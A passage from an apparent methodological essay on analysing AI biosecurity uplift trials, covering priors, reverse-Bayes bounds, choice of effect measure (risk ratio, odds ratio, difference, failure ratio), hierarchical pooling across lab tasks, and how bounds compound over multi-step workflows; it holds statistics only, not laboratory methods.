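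The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasts for the LLM arm in a 2026 repeat ran from 6% to 7.5%. An analyst who turned that range directly into a beta prior would give it the weight of about 500 participants, which would far outweigh the data from an arm of 77. But the range measures how much the forecasters disagree. Each forecaster's own uncertainty may be much wider, and people who have just seen the same result tend to agree.

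### Fixing the prior and showing its effect

An analyst who picks the prior after seeing the data can choose the bound. The FDA therefore asks companies to specify and justify the full details of the prior in the trial protocol. In some cases, it also suggests that they decide how to borrow from other trials before seeing those trials' results. Hong and colleagues ran their pooled Bayesian analysis post hoc, so it lacked this protection, but their code is public, so anyone can rerun the analysis with other priors.

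In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek worry that companies will use a favourable prior to slip in optimistic assumptions. Their two proposed rules are to state the prior clearly and to let readers assess its influence on the result. When a developer tests its own model, the favourable prior is a sceptical one, which assumes that uplift is probably small.

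The table below satisfies the second rule by giving bounds for Active Site's core sequence under several priors. It uses normal approximations for the weakly informative, historical and sceptical priors.

| Prior for the Active Site trial (own arithmetic) | One-sided 95% upper bound | Probability of a ratio above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on each success rate | 2.2 | 7% |
| Jeffreys on each success rate | 2.3 | 7% |
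| Weakly informative | 2.1 | 6% |
| Historical | 2.0 | 5% |
| Sceptical | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| Elicited, worth 10 participants per arm | 2.7 | 13% |
| Elicited, worth 50 participants per arm | 3.0 | 27% |

Four of the seven bounds lie between 2.0 and 2.3, so a reader who rejects both strong scepticism and the forecasts can largely ignore the choice of prior. A fivefold uplift is implausible under all seven priors, but a doubling is implausible under only some of them.

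In a reverse-Bayes analysis, the analyst chooses a bound and works out how strong a prior would be needed to reach it, rather than choosing a prior and computing the bound. Readers can then judge whether they believe that prior.

With a normal prior centred on no effect, the calculation is short. Let y be the observed log ratio, s its standard error and τ the standard deviation of the prior. The data's share of the weight is k = τ² / (τ² + s²), the posterior mean is ky and the posterior standard deviation is s√k. To bring the one-sided 95% bound down to a ratio T, the analyst solves

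ky + 1.645 s√k = ln T

for k, and then finds τ.

| Trial (own arithmetic, normal approximation) | Target for the one-sided 95% bound | 95% range of the prior needed | Prior probability of a ratio above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | 5 | 0.17 to 6.0 | 4% |
| Los Alamos pilot | 2 | 0.49 to 2.0 | 3% |
| Active Site | 2 | 0.20 to 5.0 | 20% |
| Active Site | 1.5 | 0.56 to 1.8 | 9% |

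After the data, the probability of exceeding the target is 5% in every row. For the Los Alamos pilot, it was below 5% before the data, so the results raised it. Anyone who uses the pilot to claim that uplift is below twofold is therefore relying entirely on the prior. The Active Site trial does provide some reassurance, because it cut the probability of a doubling from 20% to 5%. With a prior of this form, though, someone who began with more than a 20% probability of a doubling would still have a bound above 2.

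## Ratio, difference or odds: choosing the measure of uplift

The previous section's bounds were all on the risk ratio, but bounds on other measures can leave a different impression. With uniform priors, Active Site's core-sequence bound was 2.19 as a risk ratio but 5.2 percentage points as a risk difference. Saying that AI might more than double novices' success rate sounds more alarming than saying that it might help five more novices in a hundred succeed. Similarly, in two 1992 studies cited by Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, physicians' willingness to treat a patient depended on the scale used to report the treatment's effect.

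The choice of measure also affects which task seems to show the most uplift and what a trial implies for people with a different baseline.

### Four measures on two tasks

In Active Site's cell culture task, 42 of the 76 people in the internet arm succeeded (55.3%), compared with 53 of the 77 in the LLM arm (68.8%). For RNA quantification, the published effects imply 5 successes of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm and 8 of 77 (10.4%) in the LLM arm. In the formulas below, p₀ is the baseline and p₁ is the success rate in the LLM arm.

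| Measure (own arithmetic from the counts) | Formula | Cell culture | RNA quantification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | 13.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Failure ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The failure ratio, which medical statisticians call the survival ratio, compares how often people in each arm fail. A value of 0.70 means that people in the LLM arm failed about 30% less often than those in the internet arm. The failure ratio is not the reciprocal of the risk ratio, so counting failures instead of successes gives a different relative effect from the same data. Swapping success and failure only inverts the odds ratio, which in cell culture changes from 1.79 to 0.56.

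AI helped more with RNA quantification according to the risk ratio, but more with cell culture according to the other three measures. The risk ratio differs because it divides by the baseline. The 3.8-point gain in RNA quantification is more than half of its 6.6% baseline, whereas the 13.6-point gain in cell culture is only about a quarter of its 55.3% baseline.

The upper bounds also rank the two tasks in opposite orders on the two measures. With uniform priors, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the risk ratio is about 1.5 for cell culture and 3.7 for RNA quantification. The same bound on the risk difference is about 26 percentage points for cell culture and 11 for RNA quantification (own arithmetic).

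Hong and colleagues give these effects for all five tasks, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Risk ratio | Risk difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
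| RNA quantification | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Micropipetting and RNA quantification have nearly the same risk difference, about four percentage points, but their risk ratios are 1.05 and 1.58. More than three-quarters of the internet arm passed micropipetting, so its risk ratio could not have been large.

Cell culture has the strongest evidence of an effect. Its one-sided P value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who kept attending. In the latter group, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. The LLM arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one or two results like these could be due to chance. The single-task effects are also hard to separate because participants chose which tasks to work on and could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture.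 Any effect of AI on virus production therefore includes its effect on success at cell culture.

### Very low and very high baselines

The risk ratio of 2.62 from Hong and colleagues' pooled model would raise a baseline success rate of 5% to 13%, but it would raise the cell culture baseline of 55% to 144%, which is impossible.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) treats each measure as a function that turns a baseline into a predicted success rate. The table expresses an increase in success from 5% to 13.1% in each of the four measures, then applies each result to two other baselines.

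| Measure held constant (own arithmetic) | Baseline 0.5% | Baseline 5% | Baseline 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, 2.62 | 1.3% | 13.1% | 144% |
| Odds ratio, 2.86 | 1.4% | 13.1% | 78% |
| Risk difference, 8.1 points | 8.6% | 13.1% | 63% |
| Failure ratio, 0.915 | 9.0% | 13.1% | 59% |

Only the odds ratio gives a success rate between 0% and 100% for every baseline and every size of effect. At a baseline of 95%, a risk difference of more than 5 percentage points would put the success rate above 100%. The failure ratio works whenever AI helps, but it can give a negative success rate if AI makes people less likely to succeed.

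The risk ratio cannot exceed 1/p₀, where p₀ is the baseline success rate. On the cell culture task that limit is 1.81, the ratio if all 77 people in the LLM arm had succeeded. A developer could therefore truthfully report that uplift on this task was less than twofold, but no result could have shown otherwise. A low upper bound on the risk ratio is reassuring only if the baseline was low enough for a high ratio to be possible.

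At a baseline near zero, by contrast, the bound on the risk ratio becomes very large while the bound on the difference stays small, as in the earlier example with no successes in the internet arm.

### Odds ratios read as multiples

Zhang's figure of 4.16 for novices' gain in accuracy is an odds ratio, although the paper describes it as a multiple of accuracy. The paper labels the interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio confidence interval. It reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which gives a risk ratio of about 3.5.

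The arithmetic confirms this. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%. The general conversion is

risk ratio = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

where OR is the odds ratio. At a baseline of 5%, the published interval corresponds to risk ratios of about 2.4 to 5.3.

An odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio whenever there is an effect. The gap is small when success is rare in both arms and grows as success becomes more common. At the cell culture baseline of 55%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean a risk ratio of only 1.5. A reader who thought it meant success was 4.16 times as likely would greatly overestimate the effect.

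Zhang's team tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using LLMs and using only the internet, in a fixed order rather than at random. Alternating controls for differences in ability between people, but what someone learned from an LLM on one question could help them with the next. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each, and stayed in a single condition. Most of the questions therefore went to the same ten people, which is a narrow basis for a claim about novices in general.

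The choice of measure can also change which test shows the larger uplift. The mean score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 0.104 to 0.413 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The paper calls the second gap "even larger", which is true of the difference (31 points compared with 23) but not of the ratio (4.0 compared with 5.4). On a long virology task, novices with LLMs scored slightly lower than those without, 0.534 compared with 0.582. The team had given participants in both conditions the key scientific paper, which probably left less for an LLM to add.

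### Scores without a true zero

Some uplift studies grade answers on a scale instead of recording success or failure. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early example, describes a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered written questions in five areas. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Expert graders, who did not know which answers came from which arm, scored accuracy from 1 to 10. Mean accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

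Turning those gains into ratios would be a mistake, because a ratio is meaningful only when zero means "none of it", and the lowest mark on a rubric is just where the numbering starts. Suppose the experts without GPT-4 had averaged 3, an invented figure. A gain of 0.88 would then be an improvement of 29%. If OpenAI had numbered the same scale from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the average would have been 2 and the improvement 44%, for the same answers.

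The difference of 0.88 doesn't depend on where the numbering starts, but using it assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. OpenAI warns that the accuracy scores were "not linearly additive". A participant who missed a basic step got no credit for later steps in that part of the answer, so one early correction could add several points. An average gain of 0.88 could come from many people improving slightly or, more worryingly, from a few people going from useless answers to nearly complete ones.

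OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8, which gives a success rate to which all four measures apply. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every question, but again the differences were not statistically significant. The results depend on the choice of 8 as the cut-off, and any cut-off discards information. Here, a rise from 2 to 7 does not change the success rate.

Ordinal regression is a compromise that uses the order of the steps but not the distance between them. Hong and colleagues applied it to how far each participant got in the four tasks after micropipetting. They estimated the odds ratio for reaching a more advanced step, assuming that it is the same at every step of a task. The posterior probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. This is stronger evidence of a benefit than the completion rates give, but it concerns progress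 rather than completion. The LLM arm was ahead at all 22 steps except the last step of molecular cloning.

### Which measure carries over to other people

The people in a trial are rarely the people a risk assessment is about, and their baselines may differ. To apply the result to someone else, an analyst has to assume that some measure of the effect stays the same. In medicine, that measure is usually the risk ratio. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), a commentary on the statistician of that name, notes that both the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines tell clinicians to multiply a patient's own baseline risk by the published ratio.

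Statisticians have argued for decades about which measure to use. Colnet and colleagues list a dozen papers from 2017 to 2022 that advocate different practices, including ones by Doi and by Xiao, and themselves argue for the risk difference.

Part of the dispute is about collapsibility. A measure is collapsible if the effect in a whole population is a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups. The risk difference and the risk ratio are collapsible, but the odds ratio isn't. Colnet and colleagues show this with an invented trial in which the subgroups are women and everyone else. Here the ratios are inverted where necessary so that values above 1 mean the treatment makes the outcome more common.

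| Group | Outcome without treatment | Outcome with treatment | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 6 of 1,000 | 35 of 1,000 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Whole population | 26 of 1,100 | 95 of 1,100 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The odds ratio is 6.0 in both subgroups but 3.9 overall. Confounding can't be the cause, because both arms have the same mix of people. Two uplift trials can therefore produce different odds ratios even if AI had the same effect in both, because one adjusts for laboratory experience or has a more varied group of novices. This makes odds ratios awkward to compare between trials, although they work well at extreme baselines.

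Colnet and colleagues argue that the risk difference is the easiest measure to generalise. An analyst applying it to a new population needs to adjust only for characteristics that change the treatment's effect and differ between the two populations. Other measures generally also require adjustment for characteristics that only affect the baseline. The argument is strongest for continuous outcomes such as blood pressure. For yes-or-no outcomes, they say it holds only for some baselines, since someone who would have succeeded anyway can't gain anything. But in their main example, a trial of blood pressure drugs, the risk ratio for stroke was 0.6 in both lower-risk and higher-risk patients, while the risk difference varied from 0.6 to 8 percentage points.

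Huitfeldt and colleagues instead choose the measure by asking how the intervention works, building on a 1958 proposal by Mindel Sheps. She would compare how often an outcome happens if the intervention makes it less common, and how often it doesn't happen if the intervention makes it more common. Uplift makes success more common, so this means using the failure ratio.

Penicillin, for example, causes a severe allergic reaction in a small share of people. It can't add a reaction in someone who would have had one anyway. If the susceptible share is the same in every population, penicillin causes a reaction in the same fraction of the people who would otherwise have had none, whatever the baseline rate of reactions. Colnet and colleagues reach the same result with a model based on Russian roulette.

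By analogy, suppose AI access is enough to make 10% of people succeed, whatever else they lack. It then rescues 10% of those who would otherwise have failed:

- With a baseline of 6%, success rises to 15.4%, a risk ratio of 2.6.
- With a baseline of 24%, it rises to 31.6%, a risk ratio of 1.3.

The failure ratio is 0.9 in both cases.

This requires strong assumptions, as Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge. The AI must never cause failure in someone who would have succeeded alone. That assumption is doubtful, because the models in the Active Site trial often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Whether AI would be enough for a person to succeed must also be unrelated to whether they would have succeeded without it. But a person with manual skill and good judgement is more likely to succeed either way.

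Laboratory work may also fit a different mechanism. Suppose success requires both knowledge and manual skill, and AI supplies only knowledge, raising the share of people who have it from 30% to 60%. Suppose also that skill is independent of knowledge. If 20% of a group have the manual skill, AI raises success from 6% to 12%. In a group where 80% have the skill, it raises success from 24% to 48%. The risk ratio is 2 in both groups, but the failure ratio differs between them. Huitfeldt and colleagues' framework also covers this case, where the lack of the intervention guarantees failure, and matches it with the risk ratio.

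For a long procedure in which every step is necessary, the second mechanism seems more realistic, because a chatbot can't do the pipetting. But this is a judgement about how people fail, and nobody has tested it by running the same uplift trial on groups with different baselines. The Active Site tasks provide only weak evidence. Applying the cell culture effect to the RNA quantification baseline predicts a success rate of 35% with a constant failure ratio, 20% with a constant difference, 11% with a constant odds ratio and 8% with a constant risk ratio (own arithmetic). The observed rate was 10.4%. However, this compares different tasks rather than different people, and the true effect on cell culture could be close to zero, which would make all four predictions about the same.

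### What an estimate of harm needs

A risk assessment ultimately needs the number of additional successes that AI access would cause. If N people attempt a task, the expected number is

N × (p₁ − p₀) = N × p₀ × (risk ratio − 1)

The risk difference gives the number of extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts. A risk ratio, or a threshold stated as one, gives that number only when combined with a baseline success rate. With 1,000 attempts, the observed effects would mean 136 extra successes in cell culture and 38 in RNA quantification, even though RNA quantification has the larger ratio.

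Multiplying a bound on the ratio by the observed baseline does not give a bound on the difference. For the core sequence, the ratio bound of 2.19 and the observed baseline of 6.6% give 78 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, while the bound calculated directly from the difference is 52. The first figure is too high because, in the posterior, the highest ratios tend to occur with the lowest baselines.

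For people like those in the trial, the bound on the difference is therefore enough. For people with a different baseline, the choice of measure can outweigh everything else. Suppose the baseline in the group of concern is 0.1%, and take the one-sided 95% bounds for the core sequence under uniform priors:

| Measure assumed to carry over (own arithmetic) | Bound from the core sequence | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts at a 0.1% baseline |
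|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 2.19 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Risk difference | 5.2 points | 52 |
| Failure ratio | 0.944 | 55 |

The largest figure is more than 40 times the smallest, whereas the priors in the previous section changed the ratio bound for this trial by less than a factor of two. Applying only the risk ratio to a group with a very low baseline will give almost no extra successes, because of the assumption that the ratio is constant rather than because of the data. An assessment should also report the result for the risk difference, or justify the mechanism that would make the ratio constant.

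Readers can check such calculations only if the trial reports enough data. The 2010 edition of CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised trials, called for both absolute and relative effects, but Colnet and colleagues note that public health papers mostly report relative risks. Hong and colleagues say that their trial meets the 2025 edition, and they report both a difference and a ratio for every task. Their registered estimand was the difference in proportions, but the bound they offer policymakers is a ratio, "effects over 2.6X", with no baseline. The simplest remedy is to print the number of successes and participants in each arm beside every bound, since those four counts are enough to calculate any of the measures here.

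## Pooling tasks and participants in one model

Each bound so far uses a single outcome. The bound for the core sequence is based on nine successes, although participants recorded 279 across the five tasks. A model that analyses all five tasks together can be more precise, but it has to assume that the tasks have something in common. Hong and colleagues fitted such a model after the trial and estimated a core-sequence risk ratio of 1.32, compared with 0.79 from the raw counts.

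### Tasks, people and AI in one equation

Suppose person i attempts task j and succeeds with probability p. A hierarchical logistic model that fits Hong and colleagues' description is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a_j + u_i + b_j × z_i

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, a_j is higher for easier tasks, u_i is the person's skill, and z_i is 1 in the LLM arm and 0 in the internet arm. The AI effect on task j is b_j, a log odds ratio. The model is hierarchical because it treats the five b_j as draws from one normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation τ, and estimates m and τ along with the other parameters. Skill has its own distribution, centred on zero.

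For a task with a_j = −2 and b_j = 0.35, a person of average skill succeeds 12% of the time without AI and 16% with it. For someone one unit more skilled, the rates are 27% and 34%. The odds ratio is the same for both people, but the risk ratio falls from 1.35 to 1.28. To report a risk ratio for a whole arm, an analyst therefore has to average the predicted success rates over people, which Hong and colleagues did by simulation.

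The shared distribution of the b_j produces partial pooling. With no pooling, each task's estimate would depend only on that task's results. With complete pooling, all five tasks would have the same effect. Partial pooling gives each task an estimate in between:

pooled estimate = m + k × (task's own estimate − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and s is the standard error of the task's own estimate. This is the same precision weighting as in the earlier calculation with a sceptical prior, except that the other tasks now supply the centre.

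In molecular cloning, 12 of 77 people in the LLM arm and 14 of 76 in the internet arm succeeded. The log odds ratio is −0.20, with a standard error of 0.43. If τ is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, k is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.186), or 0.33, and the weighted mean effect across the five tasks is 0.33. The pooled estimate is then 0.33 + 0.33 × (−0.53) = 0.16, an odds ratio of 1.17. The same calculation for all five tasks gives these results:

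| Task (own arithmetic, τ = 0.3) | Odds ratio from the task alone | Weight on the task's own data | Partially pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 1.30 | 36% | 1.36 |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 44% | 1.55 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 33% | 1.17 |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 30% | 1.46 |
| RNA quantification | 1.65 | 20% | 1.44 |

RNA quantification, with only 13 successes, keeps the least of its own estimate. Cloning changes most, from an apparent harm to an apparent benefit.

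That change is reasonable only if nothing known in advance suggests that AI would help more with one task than with another. This is doubtful for cloning because of the AI models' frequent errors with sequences and reagents. An analyst who took these errors seriously would pull the cloning estimate less strongly towards those for the other tasks, or give cloning a separate mean.

The shortcut in the table also treats the five results as independent, although the same people produced them. If the people assigned to the LLM arm had happened to be more able, results on all five tasks would have looked better. The skill term u_i in the full model allows for this, so five favourable results from the same people don't count as five independent confirmations.

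### Four candidate models

Hong and colleagues fitted four models, two that included individual skill and two that did not. Within each pair, one model partially pooled the AI effects across tasks and the other estimated them independently. The researchers chose between the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model on how well it predicts each observation from all the others. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the actual outcomes, so a score closer to zero is better.

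| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Individual skill, effects partially pooled | −309.0 |
| Individual skill, effects independent | −310.8 |
| No individual skill, effects partially pooled | −362.7 |
| No individual skill, effects independent | −364.9 |

Adding participant skill to the model improves the score by about 54 points, but pooling the AI effects improves it by only about two. If the scores cover all 765 outcomes (153 people on five tasks), the model with both skill and pooling assigned the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 66.8%. Without pooling, that probability was 66.6%, and without skill it was 62.2%. The results therefore strongly support the idea that some participants were better than others at all five tasks, but they barely distinguish a shared AI effect from five unrelated ones.

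Model comparison has revealed large variation of this kind elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute compared statistical models of AI agents' results on the GAIA benchmark, where success rates clustered at two levels. A beta-binomial model fitted better than an ordinary binomial model, which allows less variation in success rates.

The cross-validation score also tests an easier prediction than the one the pooled model went on to make. When the method leaves out one person's result on one task, the data still include that person's other four results and more than 150 other people's results on the same task. A good score shows that the model can predict a result when it already has data on both the person and the task. To test predictions for a new task, an analyst would leave out one whole task at a time, which here would give only five tests.

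Hong and colleagues chose the model with skill and pooling, and report two main results from it. For the core sequence, the risk ratio is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability of exceeding 1. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the ratio is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of exceeding 1. They say all four models gave broadly consistent pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

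The paper describes its priors only as weakly informative, without giving the distributions. It also doesn't specify what the 1.32 measures, which could be the ratio for completing all three core tasks or an average of the ratios for the three. The public analysis code should settle both points.

The rest of this section takes 1.32 to refer to completing all three tasks, because two clues favour that reading. First, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the range 0.69 to 2.4 in its summary of the trial, immediately after the completion rates for the whole core sequence. Second, an average over the tasks should have a much narrower interval than the published one. Successes across the three tasks total 79 in the LLM arm and 65 in the internet arm, a ratio of 1.20 with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.6 (own arithmetic, ignoring that each person appears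 three times).

### Why 0.79 becomes 1.32

People in the LLM arm did better at virus production but worse at completing the whole sequence. Fourteen of them produced virus, and four of those 14 also passed the other two core tasks. In the internet arm, nine people produced virus and five of those nine passed the others. The raw core-sequence ratio is exactly the product of two parts:

0.79 = 1.54 × (4/14) / (5/9)

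The 1.54 is the risk ratio for virus production. The other part, 0.51, compares between arms how often people who produced virus had also passed everything else. METR describes the trial as showing signs of help at individual steps but no significant effect on end-to-end success, and these two ratios account for that contrast.

The pooled model has no term for such a difference between the arms. It assumes that a person's results on different tasks are correlated only through skill, that skill has the same distribution in both arms, and that AI raises the log odds of success on a given task by the same amount for everyone who attempts it. If so, people who produce virus with AI should be nearly as likely to have passed the other tasks as people who produce it in the internet arm. The model therefore treats most of the gap between 4 of 14 and 5 of 9 as chance and relies on the task results,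 which mostly favour AI.

Chance is a plausible explanation. If the nine completers were scattered at random among the 23 people who produced virus, five or more would fall in the internet arm about 20% of the time. The cross-validation scores also strongly support the model's assumption that some people are generally better than others. For these reasons, 1.32 is probably the better single estimate.

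The raw result is still worth keeping. Active Site registered that outcome in advance, and the result relies only on random assignment. The pooled estimate comes from a model the team built after seeing how few people had finished, and 217 of the 279 successes behind it come from cell culture and from micropipetting, which isn't part of the core sequence. Evidence that AI helps people with the easier tasks is useful for predicting its effect on the hard ones only if the effects are similar.

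AI could also help in a way that the model rules out. It might give weaker participants protocols that get them through individual tasks, but add little for the few people able to finish everything. Single-task success would then rise while completion stayed the same, much as happened in the trial. Hong and colleagues looked for differences of this kind only in cell culture, because the later tasks had too few successes. There, a one-standard-deviation increase in nonverbal reasoning multiplied the AI odds ratio by 0.94, but the interval of 0.39 to 2.27 is too wide to show whether stronger participants gained more or less than others.

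However, the choice between the two analyses hardly affects the upper bound. The table uses the earlier uniform-prior analysis of the raw counts and the approximation to the pooled posteriors described in the next subsection.

| Posterior quantity (own arithmetic, except the published intervals and probabilities above 1 in the pooled columns) | Core sequence, raw counts | Core sequence, pooled model | New task, pooled model |
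|---|---|---|---|
| Median risk ratio | 0.81 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| 95% credible interval | 0.24 to 2.66 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Probability of a ratio above 1 | 36% | 78% | 86% |
| Probability of a ratio above 2 | 7% | 7% | 13% |

Pooling raises the centre of the core-sequence posterior and narrows its spread. These changes nearly cancel at the upper end, so the answer to whether AI could have doubled the completion rate is about the same with or without pooling. But pooling reverses the answer to whether AI helped at all, so readers interested in that question have to decide how far to trust the pooled model.

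### A bound for a task that nobody tested

The number 2.62 appears twice in Hong and colleagues' results, by coincidence. It is the upper confidence limit on the ratio for completing the core sequence, calculated from the nine successes alone, and also the upper credible limit on the ratio for one new task, from the pooled model. If the analysis includes only the participants who kept attending, the confidence limit becomes 2.64. Quoting "2.6" without naming the limit is therefore ambiguous, and the difference matters because a limit on one task is a much weaker statement about a workflow than a limit on the workflow itself.

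The paper's discussion section adds to the confusion by citing the limit in a sentence about average task-level uplift. The effect on one new task is a different estimand from the mean effect across many tasks, and it is more uncertain because the new task may differ from the mean. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a post on two of the uplift trials, also wrongly describes the central estimate, 1.42, as a 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement", when it refers to success at a whole task.

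Readers can work with the new-task posterior without rerunning the model by approximating it as lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the ratio has a normal distribution. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96. Their midpoint is 0.33, and dividing the distance between them by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 0.32. The one-sided 95% upper bound is then

e^(0.33 + 1.645 × 0.32) ≈ 2.4

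The approximation gives an 85% probability that the ratio exceeds 1, close to the published 85.5%. Its median is 1.39. Its mean is 1.46, above the published posterior mean of 1.42, so the true posterior has a slightly thinner upper tail than a lognormal. The same method gives a log centre of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.31 for the core sequence.

The weight the new-task bound deserves depends on τ, the variation in the AI effect between tasks, and five tasks are too few to estimate τ with much precision. Even if Active Site had measured the effect on each task without error, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the standard deviation of the five values. Given the actual standard errors, the five odds ratios vary no more than they would by chance alone, so τ could be zero. A standard 95% interval for τ is 0 to about 0.8.

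| Assumed τ (own arithmetic from the five odds ratios) | Odds ratio for molecular cloning | One-sided 95% upper bound on the odds ratio for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 6.1 |

All three values of τ are compatible with the trial, but the bound for a new task more than triples between the lowest and the highest. The full model averages over τ, weighting each value partly by its prior, so a prior that favours small values will produce a low bound with little support from the data. The prior on τ therefore matters more here than the prior on the mean effect, and an analyst who reports a bound for new tasks should show it under at least two priors on τ. Adding participants would not solve this, because a trial of 1,500 people on the same five tasks would still have only five effects from which to estimate the variation.

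The model draws the difficulty of the "typical" task from the range of difficulties in its data, so the 2.4 bound averages over easy and hard tasks. The bound would be too low for a task that almost nobody completes without AI, because a given odds ratio means a larger risk ratio when the baseline success rate is lower.

### From one task to a workflow

If AI raises the chance of passing each step of a workflow, the gains could multiply. Three steps with a ratio of 1.42 each would give a ratio of 1.42³, or about 2.9, for the whole workflow.

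The bound on the combined effect of the three steps depends on how their uncertain effects are related. If one unknown ratio applies to all three steps, the combined bound is the single-task bound cubed. If the ratios are instead independent draws from the lognormal posterior, all three are unlikely to be high at once. The log of their product is still centred on 3 × 0.33, but its standard deviation is √3 × 0.32 rather than 3 × 0.32.

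| Three-step workflow (own arithmetic, steps independent) | One-sided 95% upper bound | One-sided 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One effect shared by all steps | 13 | 18 |
| Separate effects for each step | 6.7 | 8 |

The posterior from a hierarchical model would fall between these rows, because the tasks share a mean that is itself uncertain. Either way, the bound for the workflow is alarming even though the bound of 2.4 for one task is reassuring.

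Both rows assume that success at one step is independent of success at the next, but the trial results contradict this. Active Site's summary describes the probability of completing the core sequence as the product of the probabilities for each task. That is correct if each probability after the first is conditional on passing the earlier tasks, but not if they are the overall success rates, whose product is 1.2% in the internet arm and 2.0% in the LLM arm. At those rates, about two people in the whole trial would have finished, but nine did. Part of the excess comes from the trial's design, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. But even without cell culture in the product, the expected number is only about four.

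Skill explains most of the rest, and it also weakens the compounding. For example, if one novice in ten is gifted and passes any step 80% of the time, while the other nine each pass 10% of the time, AI that multiplies everyone's odds of passing by 1.5 raises these rates to about 86% and 14%.

- On a single step, the success rate for the whole group rises from 17% to 21.4%, a ratio of 1.26.
- On all three steps, it rises from 5.2% to 6.6%, which is also a ratio of 1.26.

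The ratio for all three steps is lower than the 2.0 (1.26³) that independent steps would give, because nearly everyone who finishes is gifted and was likely to pass each step anyway. The gain compounds for an ordinary novice, whose chance of finishing almost triples, but only from about 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. This would explain how the pooled model can give a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task and only 1.32 for a sequence of three.

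Hong and colleagues' planning figures show a milder version of this effect. They assumed that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.09 in cell culture, 1.46 in cloning and 1.5 in virus production. The product of these ratios is 2.4, but they also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and at virus production, which lowered the planned ratio for the whole sequence to 2.15.

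The raw result is hard to reconcile with the compounded figures. An 18-fold increase on the observed baseline of 6.6% would give a success rate of 118%, and an eightfold increase would have meant about 40 completions in the LLM arm instead of four. Even a ratio of 2.9 would have meant 14 or 15 completions. The uniform-prior analysis of the nine successes gives a probability of only about 2% that the core-sequence ratio is above 2.9.

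The distinction matters when people forecast the consequences of a given uplift ratio. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM arm and 5% of the internet arm completed all three core tasks. On that assumption, the median forecast of the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The assumed ratio is fivefold for the whole sequence, which three independent steps would produce with a ratio of only 1.71 each. The new-task posterior gives a 26% probability that a single task's ratio is at least that high. Based on the nine successes, the probability of a fivefold ratio for the sequence is 0.2%.

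An analyst who needs a bound for a workflow should compute it from people who attempted the whole workflow, even if few of them finished. If a trial tested only separate tasks, the analyst has to assume how strongly success on one task correlates with success on another, and should report the bound for several assumed correlations.

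## From the trial to the people and models of concern

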